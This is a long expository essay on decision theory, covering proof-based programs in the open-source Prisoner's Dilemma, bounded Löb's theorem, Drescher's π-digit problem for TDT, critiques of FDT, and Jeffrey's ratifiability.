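The same argument works for CUPOD if "defects" replaces "cooperates". A short proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would make CUPOD defect, so such a proof exists, and both copies defect. These two generous programs therefore get 1 each, less than the 2 each that two suspicious programs get.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence about its own provability, so it doesn't have to work through an endless chain of proofs. The people who expected such a chain overlooked this self-reference.

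### How long can the proof be?

Ordinary Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists. For DUPOC to find it, the proof must also have no more than k characters. The limited version of the theorem therefore needs some further conditions:

- The system can write the number k in roughly log k characters. A trillion, for example, takes only 13 digits.
- If a proof has n characters, the system can verify it with another proof whose length is at most a fixed multiple of n.
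- The search limit grows fast enough compared with log k. A limit of k characters easily meets this condition.

Under these conditions, a single proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k, so the resulting proof fits within the limit when k is large.

The derivation is sound, but it doesn't establish how large k has to be. Critch and colleagues set k to a trillion in their puzzle about CUPOD, but their theorem covers only "large" k, and they leave calculating the actual proof lengths as an open problem. For very small k, the audience's guess is right. No proof of this kind fits in ten characters, so DUPOC(10) defects against its copy and CUPOD(10) cooperates with its copy. Changing k can therefore reverse what both programs do, even though the verbal rules don't mention it.

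Critch and colleagues assume the second condition because realistic proof systems seem to meet it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specified a particular proof system and checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They proved a weaker condition, in which the length of the second proof may grow as fast as the 16th power of n. The weaker condition is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs far shorter than k. They proved only that a threshold exists.

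### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD and that CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they do opposite things, but swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them in the proof system. A proof about cooperation might be slightly longer than the matching proof about defection, so that only one fits within the length limit.

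Duclaux and colleagues removed this difficulty by using a proof system that treats the two acts alike. An axiom represents one act by 0 and the other by 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the acts in any proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

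If both proof searches succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, so DUPOC would have proved a false statement, that CUPOD cooperates. Both searches must therefore fail. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every k, but only for a proof system with this symmetry.

### A mistake in the 2022 paper

Critch and colleagues also defined a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The aim was to avoid exploitation. As an easy exercise, they asked what DIMCID does against CooperateBot, and gave the answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues showed that for large k, DIMCID defects:

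1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects against CooperateBot.
2. "DIMCID cooperates" is then provably false, so a few more lines prove "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects".
3. DIMCID finds a proof of this statement and defects.
4. So a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect. By the limited version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists if k is large enough, and DIMCID defects.

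This argument doesn't depend on what CooperateBot does, so DIMCID defects against every other program too. Like the agent that takes $5, DIMCID mistakenly treats a logical if-then statement as a counterfactual. Critch and colleagues had written the program out exactly and knew Löb's theorem well, but still answered this question by following the verbal rule.

The mistake is easy to make because DIMCID's cooperative counterpart, CIMCIC, behaves as one would hope. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For large k, two CIMCICs cooperate, even though they might seem likely to wait for each other. CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC.

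### Does PrudentBot still work with a limit?

Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to hold for programs with limited searches, given the right parameters. Duclaux and colleagues found a difficulty when PrudentBot has the same limit of k characters for both its tests. To prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that DUPOC's search fails. Nobody knows whether a proof that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails can fit within about k characters.

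PrudentBot cooperates with both DUPOC and its own copy if it finds the proofs it needs. Otherwise, it defects against DUPOC and may also defect against its copy. Giving the second test a larger limit might help. The larger limit would serve the same purpose as the stronger proof system in the original definition, though someone would still have to choose it.

### Is proof search too fragile?

All these programs need proofs that may be impractical to find. The programs of Critch and colleagues search for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 10^20 strings of length ten, and a useful proof would be much longer.

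Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't affect their theorems. If both programs started with the right proof, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. But the programmers would need to know roughly what the opponent looks like in advance, and the right proof depends on the details of both programs. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and flexibility. In 2022 they left open whether two DUPOCs could finish and cooperate on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues also found running the searches impractical, so instead they proved what the programs would do.

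It may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of some opponents, such as large neural networks. DUPOC would then defect even if the opponent was going to cooperate.

The results also hold when the programs aren't certain about each other. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that still has to find a proof, but only that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% if q is 99%.

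### Running the opponent instead

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the opponent and added a way to stop. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, uses a small probability ε:

```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(grounded_fairbot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain therefore eventually ends in cooperation, and every earlier run copies that result, so both programs always cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain takes 20 runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

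Unlike FairBot, this program sometimes loses to DefectBot, which gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average. A cooperative opponent gets 2, so defecting gains nothing as long as ε is at most one half. A smaller ε reduces the loss to DefectBot but makes the chain longer. The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, so like FairBot it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses how to avoid this.

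*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that ε-grounded FairBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other, setting aside the limit on proof length. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at random or copies DUPOC, so it cooperates if DUPOC does. DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. Such a proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem, it exists.

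ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's second test, which requires proof that the opponent always defects against DefectBot. The two cooperate if the test instead requires a minimum probability of defection that is no higher than 1 − ε.

With three players, the number of runs can keep growing instead of dying out as it does with two. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run leads to 2 − 2ε new runs on average. With ε at 5%, that is 1.9, so the runs tend to multiply. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) introduces new programs that run their opponents and can sustain many more outcomes than Oesterheld's originals. Its results are strongest when all the programs can see the same random numbers. Without these, programs that run each other can't achieve every outcome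 that Tennenholtz's approach of comparing source code can.

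## Is the fault in the theory or in the way it was written down?

DIMCID defects against every opponent, but nobody concludes from this that it is wrong to guard against exploitation. Critch and colleagues had a sensible aim and wrote a program that doesn't achieve it. When an algorithm for a decision theory does something foolish, the theory's supporters can likewise say that the theory is fine and that somebody wrote it down badly.

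Supporters of a theory often have fair grounds to blame an unwelcome result on the formal version, because a verbal theory leaves many choices to whoever turns it into an algorithm. But they could use the same defence against any unwelcome result. If they always do so and never offer a better formal version, nothing could count against the theory.

### Can an agent control a digit of π?

In 2010 Gary Drescher described a case in which an agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) acts as if it could control a digit of π. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) extends causal graphs to represent computations as well. When the agent considers an output, it sets the result of its own computation to that output and changes every other computation that depends on it. Drescher asked Yudkowsky what "depends on" means, and published their exchange as *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory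 (TDT)*.

Yudkowsky answered that another computation depends on the agent's if the agent can suppose that its own computation has a particular output and, given what it already knows, infer something new about the other one. This works in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that supposes it returns "one" can infer that the predictor's simulation of it also returned "one".

In Drescher's problem, both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor works out whether two statements are true:

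- D: the agent would take only the large box if it saw $1,000,000 there.
- E: a certain digit of π, very far along, is zero.

She puts the million in the large box if exactly one of these statements is true. The agent knows this rule and knows which digit she picked, but it can't calculate the digit's value, so it starts with a 10% probability that the digit is zero.

Now suppose the agent sees the million. It reasons as follows:

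1. Exactly one of D and E is true, because the box is full.
2. If my computation returns "one box", D is true, so E is false and the digit isn't zero.
3. If my computation returns "both boxes", D is false, so E is true and the digit is zero.
4. Supposing an output therefore tells me something new about the digit, so the digit depends on my computation.

If the agent wants the digit to be zero strongly enough, it takes both boxes to bring this about, even though nobody can choose a digit of π.

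One participant in the discussion defended taking both boxes because everyone who does so after seeing the million finds that the digit is zero. Drescher replied by asking readers to imagine many trials with different digits. The digit is zero in about 10% of them, whatever kind of agent is choosing. Agents that would take one box find the million in 90% of trials, while agents that would take both find it in 10%.

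### Dai's world program

Dai showed how UDT1 handles the problem by writing it as a world program. He represented the agent's wish for a zero digit as a bonus of $1 billion. With the names changed, the program is:

```
def world(i):
    zero = (digit i of pi is 0)
    bonus = 1000000000 if zero else 0
    # the predictor simulates the agent seeing a full box
    forecast_one = (agent(i, "full") == "one")
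    if forecast_one != zero:
        # exactly one is true, so the large box is full
        if agent(i, "full") == "one":
            return 1000000 + bonus
        else:
            return 1001000 + bonus
    else:
        # the large box is empty
        if agent(i, "empty") == "one":
            return bonus
        else:
            return 1000 + bonus
```

An agent that sees an empty box should take both boxes, since this gets it $1,000 and doesn't affect the forecast. Its output on seeing a full box matters more:

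| Output on seeing a full box | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit isn't zero (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Box empty, $1,000,001,000 | Box full, $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |
| Both boxes | Box full, $1,001,001,000 | Box empty, $1,000 | $100,101,000 |

The agent has a 10% chance of the bonus in both rows, so the bonus doesn't affect the comparison. UDT1 takes one box, which is better by $799,100 on average. As Dai explained, UDT1 works out what depends on its output before using its input. At that stage it doesn't have the information that exactly one of D and E is true, so it can't derive anything about the digit from its output.

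### Yudkowsky's two repairs

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of TDT was unfinished and suggested two ways to complete it. The one he preferred depends on how the agent learned a fact. The agent knows only from looking at a box that exactly one of D and E is true, so the box belongs in the causal graph as an effect of both. Changing D then changes what is in the box but not the digit.

He admitted that this rule looked rather ad hoc, but it also helped with another problem. Suppose a reliable predictor tells an agent that the agent and a stranger will make the same choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The stranger might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If the predictor knows about the match only because it worked out both choices and compared them, the agent's cooperating won't change what is written on the paper.

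Drescher doubted that one can separate reasoning from observation in this way. When a computer proves a theorem and displays the result, it is unclear whether the agent has learned it by reasoning or by looking at a screen. A predictor could also calculate from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the box is full, then tell an agent whose eyes are closed.

Yudkowsky also suggested mapping out which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true. Drescher pointed out that an agent with such a map could use it to find out directly what payoff follows from each output, and wouldn't need the rest of TDT. Dai said this was basically his approach in UDT1.

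Yudkowsky's one-sentence version of TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* does not imply that an agent controls π, so the fault could lie in the definition of "depends on". But TDT needs a definition of that phrase to give an answer even in Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky had no finished alternative. Drescher's problem therefore counts against TDT as it could be applied in 2010, though a better version may be possible.

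### Two programs for the same story

Drescher thought that Dai had written the right world program, but he asked what made it right. One could write another program for the same story by changing the predictor's line:

```
forecast_one = (copy(i, "full") == "one")
```

Here `copy` is a separate program whose code happens to be identical to the agent's. If the agent supposes that it returns something else, `copy` still returns what it did before, so the forecast doesn't change. Without the bonus, the average payoffs are:

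- if `copy` takes one box: $900,100 for one box and $901,000 for both
- if `copy` takes both boxes: $100,900 for one box and $101,000 for both

The agent should now take both boxes in either case, as a causal theorist would advise. Yet the two world programs return the same payoff when they run, because `agent` and `copy` always give the same answer. The programs differ only in what would happen if the agent returned an answer other than the one it actually returns. Drescher worried that whoever writes the world program already decides what depends on the agent's choice, which the decision theory should work out.

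Dai answered that a real agent would care about all possible world programs, instead of receiving a single one from a helpful author. It would use its memories and observations to work out which of those programs call it with its current input.

Another participant proposed a test for where the fault lies. If two translations of a story give different payoffs for some possible output, the story is underspecified. If the payoffs match for every possible output but a theory gives different advice for the two translations, the theory is at fault. By this test, Drescher's two programs are different problems. Drescher replied that the story already specifies everything that physically happens and omits only the counterfactuals, which a decision theory is mainly meant to supply.

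Drescher's reply seems right. Causal theorists and their opponents can agree about every physical event in a story and still write different programs. Dai's answer doesn't remove the difficulty, since an agent that considers all programs still has to decide whether `copy` would have returned something else.

### What FDT's formula leaves out

The formula for FDT is, in outline,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(x) = a)) × U(o)

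Here x is what the agent knows about its problem, FDT(x) is the output of its decision function, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. "Do" stands for one of Pearl's interventions. Pearl's version of CDT has do(a) in the same place, because the agent sets its physical act instead of the function's output.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, both must show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that they "subjunctively depend" on the same function. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent also depends on the same function as the agent, but a lesion that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes doesn't. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes if the lesion is the only cause of the cancer. Neither standard CDT nor standard EDT recommends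 both. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) bases its case for FDT on the same relation.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to calculate the formula's probabilities for an output that the function doesn't return. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published parts of his referee report on their paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He raised three difficulties with the missing calculation:

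- Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to derive a contradiction from it. If FDT's suppositions work like that, everything follows from them, including that box B is empty, that it holds a million, and that it contains a round square.
- An agent that remains certain of basic arithmetic, while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, no longer has coherent probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to adapt a theorem of Joyce's that derives expected utility from simpler principles, but Joyce's theorem assumes coherence.
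- It is unclear what else the agent should hold fixed. If FDT returned a different act in this problem, would it still return the same acts in all other problems? If not, an agent might choose an act here because of its benefits somewhere else.

Schwarz's Procreation example shows how much can depend on this supposition. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose existing is worth 100 to him, having children would reduce that value by 30, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that he wouldn't exist if FDT recommended having none. FDT then values having children at 70 and having none at 50, so he has children, even though he already exists and his choice can't change that.

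A commenter objected that the father must have faced the same choice because of the grandfather, and so on back without end, which makes the case impossible. Schwarz replied that he meant a case where the father only probably chose the same way.

He also asked why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box in this situation, which is an ordinary supposition because such agents could exist. If this works, part of the trouble comes from the way Yudkowsky and Soares stated their theory. They would still need a rule for what else changes under the new supposition, because they want the forecast to change and the lesion to stay the same.

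### Which algorithm is the agent running?

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT would be indeterminate even if somebody solved the problem of false suppositions. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the minus sign means "negative" on both, but they run the same algorithm in different notation if it means "positive" on the foreign one. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical objects, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people choose to read them.

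Under one interpretation, an agent and the predictor's simulation of it run the same algorithm, so the agent should take one box, but under another they run different algorithms, so it should take both. Most accounts of computation also allow one object to run many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under some interpretation, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

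A defender of FDT replied that anyone who thinks the mind is a kind of computation already needs facts about which computation is running, and agreed that a good account shouldn't find every algorithm in every object. Another reply is that the notation doesn't matter, because knowing what one calculator shows helps you work out what the other shows. An agent can use the same test to find copies of itself. But this test is almost exactly Yudkowsky's 2010 definition of "depends on", and by that definition Drescher's agent controls a digit of π.

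MacAskill also points out that a predictor needn't model the agent. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Under FDT, the link between choice and forecast would then count as a mere correlation, and the agent would take both boxes. If one gradually made the predictor more sophisticated, FDT's advice would suddenly change at some point. The defender answered that all theories of expected utility have switching points, since an option worth 1 beats an option worth 0.999. But those two options are almost equally good. The same is true at FDT's switching point only if the agent can be partly confident that the predictor is modelling it, so that the value of taking one box rises gradually.

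*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a newsletter essay, considers a way to supply the missing calculation. The agent could ask what it would expect if it learned that its algorithm returns a certain act. But if it learned that its algorithm returns "smoke", it would expect to have the lesion, so it would choose not to smoke, the result FDT's designers wanted to avoid.

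One could let the agent draw such conclusions only about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. But suppose a program checks people for the lesion, then damages the health of those who have it and makes them want to smoke. The agent can draw conclusions about this program, so it again refuses to smoke, even though smoking is still harmless.

Some readers of the essay replied that causal theories have similar gaps. Lewis's account of causation, for example, relies on which possible world is closest to ours, and it isn't obvious what determines that. The comparison is fair for definitions, but people can often test causal claims by experiment, and nobody can run an experiment in which a function returns a different output for the same input.

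### An objection that rewriting won't remove

MacAskill's Bomb case is an objection to FDT itself. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right. According to FDT, the agent should take Left.

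An agent disposed to take Left faces a bomb only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10^−24, while an agent disposed to take Right nearly always pays $100. The disposition to take Left is better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb, so it knows what will happen if it takes Left.

FDT recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer $1, even to avoid ruin, when the blackmailer is good at predicting who will pay. A better account of logical counterfactuals would not change this advice, because it follows directly from the idea that the agent sets the output of a function that the predictor also ran. FDT's supporters generally accept the advice. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to follow it, but he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

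### FDT as a search through programs

A 2026 reconstruction of FDT avoids false suppositions. It represents the decision problem as a program that takes a policy and returns a payoff. The agent runs this program on every possible policy and picks the one with the highest payoff. For a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, the program calls the policy twice, once for each player. With the payoffs in the reconstruction, the policy "cooperate" scores 10 and "defect" scores −5, so the agent cooperates. The agent never has to consider what would happen if a fixed function returned a different output, because each run uses a different policy.

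The reconstruction also represents CDT's view of Newcomb's problem as a program. In this program, the predictor runs the policy and fills the boxes, and then an extra line replaces the policy's output with a choice the predictor couldn't foresee, so taking both boxes is best. On this reconstruction, causal theorists and FDT's supporters agree about how to choose but disagree about what the world is like.

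This makes FDT much easier to understand, but somebody still has to decide that the twin's line should call the policy, and Drescher had asked in 2010 what justifies such a decision. The reconstruction also leaves open how an agent would build the program. It differs from the formula for FDT because it compares whole policies, as UDT1.1 does, so even if it works perfectly, it may vindicate a different theory.

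### Does formalising a theory obscure it?

In the discussion of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a sceptic argues that formalisations can "obscure more than they reveal" unless people use them very carefully. His example is spurious proofs, which he says arise because theorists replaced the counterfactual "if" with the logical "if" so that they could use existing proof systems. He thinks almost any other approach would avoid the five-and-ten problem, so avoiding it is little evidence that an approach is right. He would rather see philosophical arguments for a theory than a formal system with a few nice properties.

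The post's author replied that other theories have their own versions of the problem. An EDT agent that is certain it will take $5 has no defined expected utility for taking $10. A CDT agent can value taking $10, but if physics has already determined that it will take $5, it has to imagine a violation of physics to do so. If there were a demon that would destroy the universe whenever anything violated the laws of physics, the CDT agent would think that taking $10 would destroy the universe, even though the demon shouldn't matter because nothing ever violates those laws.

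The sceptic conceded that the problem was broader than he had thought, though he still considered it hard only for particular systems. Schwarz would probably reject the example about CDT, since many versions of the theory don't require the agent to imagine anything impossible. The sceptic is right that we can learn little about counterfactuals in general from a repair for one formal system. But he could identify the confusion between two kinds of "if" so precisely only because somebody had written an agent that made that mistake.

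### Right choices and ways of choosing

A theory can define which choices are right without giving a method for making them. MacAskill contrasts the rule that checkmate wins a chess game with advice such as not bringing out the queen too early. Philosophers call the first a criterion of rightness and the second a decision procedure. Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, often advise people to follow simple rules instead of calculating, because calculating may lead to worse results.

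A causal theorist can use this distinction to defend CDT. If CDT is only a criterion, an algorithm that follows its formula step by step may be a bad way to satisfy it. MacAskill also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether FDT evaluates acts, agents or procedures. The answer affects their claim that FDT agents end up richer. Schwarz notes that an agent who already sees that a transparent box is full gets more by taking both boxes, while an agent disposed to take one box is more likely to find it full. An engineer designing an agent would care about its disposition, but Schwarz doesn't think this settles which act is rational.

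The distinction between a criterion and a procedure means that only some of an algorithm's faults are also faults in the theory. Faults that come from the order of a list, a limit on proof length or a shortage of computing time belong to the procedure. An undefined counterfactual is a problem for the criterion too, because "the right act is the one that would have the best consequences" doesn't identify any act until somebody explains what "would" means.

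### Three checks

When an algorithm gives a bad result, three checks help to decide how much it counts against the theory:

- Does the behaviour survive a change of formalism?
- Do the theory's supporters accept the algorithm as theirs?
- Does the world program build in the answer?

Sometimes the fault is only in the program. Reordering the list, for example, fixes the algorithm that picked Med. The five-and-ten problem is harder to dismiss as a programming mistake, because agents that use a logical inductor, which replaces proofs with probabilities, can also keep taking $5, though for a different reason.

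Supporters of a decision theory don't always accept the algorithm that critics attribute to them. Dai wrote UDT1 himself and accepted that its failure in the game with two copies was a fault. Joyce denies that a CDT agent in Murder Lesion should act on her first calculation, so the advice to shoot straight away doesn't count against his version. But he still thinks shooting is permissible, which counts against his version for anyone who finds that unacceptable. On EDT, Schwarz says that many people, from the mathematician Kolmogorov to the philosopher Alan Hájek, have rejected the idea that a conditional probability is undefined whenever its condition has probability zero. An evidential theorist who agrees with them can reject the calculation that ends in 0/0, but she then has to say what the probability is. The example of the agent that attributes its better act to cosmic rays shows that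 a defined probability can still lead to a bad choice.

A world program can also assume one side of a dispute. Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem rules out the $1,001,000 outcome, and a causal theorist can fairly object that this assumes what she denies. That objection doesn't apply to the five-and-ten problem, where the program just pays the agent whichever amount it takes.

A causal decision theorist can't easily blame the loss in Oesterheld and Conitzer's box sale on a careless translation of her theory. Their argument uses only CDT's own formula and the buyer's beliefs about what is already in the boxes, so it doesn't need a world program that links the buyer's choice to the prediction. She can still argue that it is rational to buy the box.

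## How have theorists changed what they say in words?

Theorists who accept that a theory is at fault have to restate it. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book gave EDT its formula, did this several times.

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey advised agents to choose the act with the highest expected utility, using probabilities conditional on the act. He wanted a theory that needed no causal notions. He later decided that this advice was sometimes wrong, because he came to think that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the second edition (1983), he therefore advised agents to choose a ratifiable act, which is one that still looks best to an agent who supposes that she has finally decided on it.

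With a 99% accurate predictor, the test gives these results:

| Supposed decision | Chance that box B is full | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If the agent supposes that she has decided on one box, she would rather take both, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, so EDT now seemed to give the causal theorist's answer without mentioning causes.

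### An exact version of the test

Jeffrey defined ratifiability only informally, in terms of the probabilities an agent thinks he would have "if he finally decided to perform that act". Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, set out an exact version. The value of an act B, on the supposition that the agent has decided on A, is

EU(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × U(B and K)

and A is ratifiable if EU(A | A) is at least as high as EU(B | A) for every alternative B. The sum runs over states K that the agent's acts don't influence. Somebody has to pick out those states, which takes causal judgement, so the exact test needs the notions that Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. Skyrms adds that anyone who has the right list of states can find the best act more simply by using CDT's formula.

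Jeffrey could try to keep causes out by using EDT's formula inside the test. But an agent who is certain to carry out her decision gives every other act a probability of zero, so those acts have no value to compare. If she might slip and do something else, those acts do have values, but the values can mislead her. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed this second problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone, an example Jeffrey reported in the 1983 edition.

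Suppose the clones always decide alike, slip 1% of the time, and always slip together. An agent supposes she has decided to defect. If she does defect, so does her clone, and she gets 1. If she slips and cooperates, her clone slips too, and she gets 2. Defecting therefore fails the test and cooperating passes, although the test was meant to rule out choices like cooperating. On Skyrms's definition, the clone's act is a state that stays the same whatever she does, so defecting passes.

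### When no act passes, or several do

Skyrms's definition also has a problem, which his Mean Demon case shows. A demon perfectly predicts the agent's choice and punishes it. She loses 50 for taking act 1 if the demon predicted it, 100 for taking act 2 if the demon predicted it, and nothing for an act the demon didn't predict. If she supposes that she has decided on act 1, act 2 looks better by 50. If she supposes that she has decided on act 2, act 1 looks better by 100, so neither act is ratifiable. Jeffrey's 1965 formula at least gave an answer, which was to take act 1 and lose 50 instead of 100.

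An agent with no ratifiable option might avoid the problem by choosing at random, but Skyrms points out that randomising could lower her payoff, or the demon might predict the result. In Joyce's 2009 version of Murder Lesion, the agent has a 30% chance of having a lesion that would make her miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. Neither shooting nor refraining is ratifiable, and Joyce shows that tossing a coin to decide wouldn't help. How the coin lands is independent of the lesion, so deciding to toss it leaves the chance of a lesion at 30%. Shooting is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, refraining 0 and the toss 2, so the agent would rather shoot than toss the coin.

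Schwarz complains that rules based on ratifiability often give no advice in the cases they were meant for, though he notes that every existing version of decision theory gives none in some cases.

The opposite happens in Skyrms's Nice Demon case, where a demon rewards the choice it predicted. Act 1 pays 1 and act 2 pays 2 if the demon predicted them, and otherwise they pay nothing. Both acts are ratifiable, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them. Schwarz mentions two possible rules:

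- Choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility.
- Choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it.

In Skyrms's example, the agent starts 90% sure that the demon predicted act 1. Under the first rule, act 1 scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and act 2 scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so she takes act 1. Under the second rule, act 1 scores 1 and act 2 scores 2, so she takes act 2. Both rules fit the instruction to choose a ratifiable act.

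Skyrms proved a result that supports ratifiability. If an agent knows that she will take in some information, update on it and then maximise expected utility, and also knows how she would break any tie, she can be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, she is therefore certain from the start that she will take both boxes, so EDT's value for one-boxing is undefined (0/0). In the Mean Demon case, no agent can have this much self-knowledge, because no act is ratifiable.

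In *Ratifiability and stability* (1988), Rabinowicz rejected Jeffrey's test of whether a choice would still look best once the agent had made it. In 1985 he had thought that she should give the result some weight, but he now argued that it gives her no reason for or against any option. According to Skyrms, Rabinowicz advised an agent with no ratifiable act to take whichever act currently has the highest expected utility, even if she expects to regret it. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein listed Jeffrey's test among several attempts to repair EDT by letting the agent reconsider, and judged that these had largely failed.

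### What Jeffrey withdrew

Jeffrey later acknowledged that ratifiability fails in certain cases, and referred readers to the 1990 printing of his book. In papers from 1988 and 1993, he restated the idea in terms of how an agent's probabilities change as she deliberates. He still thought that Newcomb's problem was a genuine decision.

Jeffrey (1999) gave up that assumption in *Decision*, an undated chapter of an online book whose preface he signed in December 1999. He argues that in a genuine decision, the agent's probabilities for her acts change as she deliberates, while the probability of each state given each act stays fixed. Newcomb problems violate this condition, often because they supply too much information.

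Suppose someone tells the agent that 99% of people who take both boxes find box B empty, that 1% of people who take one box find it empty, and that 99% of people whose box B is empty took both. By Jeffrey's formula, the odds that she takes both boxes are

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1

So she must think there is a 50% chance that she will take both boxes, and she can't make up her mind without rejecting one of the figures. This argument works only if the problem includes the third figure, but many versions, including the one used for EDT's formula above, give only the first two.

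Jeffrey's other argument covers those versions too. He illustrates it with the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. In Jeffrey's example, a smoker thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad version of the gene:

| | Continue smoking | Get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People with the bad gene | 90% | 20% |
| People with the good gene | 50% | 1% |

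She works out from these figures that her chance of cancer is 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. Quitting looks better by 1.8 units of utility. But if she found out which gene she had, her chance of cancer would be the same whether or not she quit. Continuing would then look better by 4.2 units with the bad gene and by 4.96 with the good one.

The figures of 9.3% and 2.5% therefore change with her opinion about her gene. Jeffrey concluded that she is finding out what her genes have already inclined her to do, rather than really deciding whether to smoke. He compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of an endlessly climbing staircase, which makes sense step by step but not as a whole.

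Jeffrey thus returned to his 1965 formula but limited it to genuine decisions. This keeps Newcomb's problem from being a counterexample to the formula, but an agent facing the two boxes gets no advice, although she can plainly take one box or both. Jeffrey thought this was why the problem seems so bizarre.

### From computations to functions

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky summarised TDT in a sentence that begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement" and extends this to every other instance and simulation of the same computation.

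He also gave a three-sentence version, which is closer to a procedure. It describes the causal graph that Drescher later asked about, which includes computations, and adds that the agent should account for what it knows about its own computation's starting state before changing the result.

Yudkowsky argued that an ordinary causal graph can't correctly represent two calculators working on the same sum. If somebody knows the exact starting state of each, the graph implies that she can learn nothing about one display by seeing the other, yet she will expect them to match. The graph therefore needs a node for the answer to the sum, with an arrow to each display.

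Yudkowsky thought that TDT, set up correctly, would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He admitted that he couldn't yet say how to draw the graph when computations depend on each other, when they are only loosely correlated, or when one reasons about another without simulating it. A predictor that reads an agent's code and looks for a proof is reasoning about the agent without simulating it.

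In their 2017 paper on FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent should regard what it decides as the result of a fixed mathematical function. The function's task is to work out which result of "this very function" would turn out best.

Theorists have mainly changed from talking about a computation to talking about a function. A function only pairs inputs with outputs, so two programs that reach the same answers by different steps compute the same function, though it is less clear whether they perform the same computation. Dai had already allowed for such programs in 2009, when he included subroutines that differ from the agent's code but always give the same answers. The words "this very function" also make the self-reference explicit. In 2009, Yudkowsky had left it to an unwritten formal construction.

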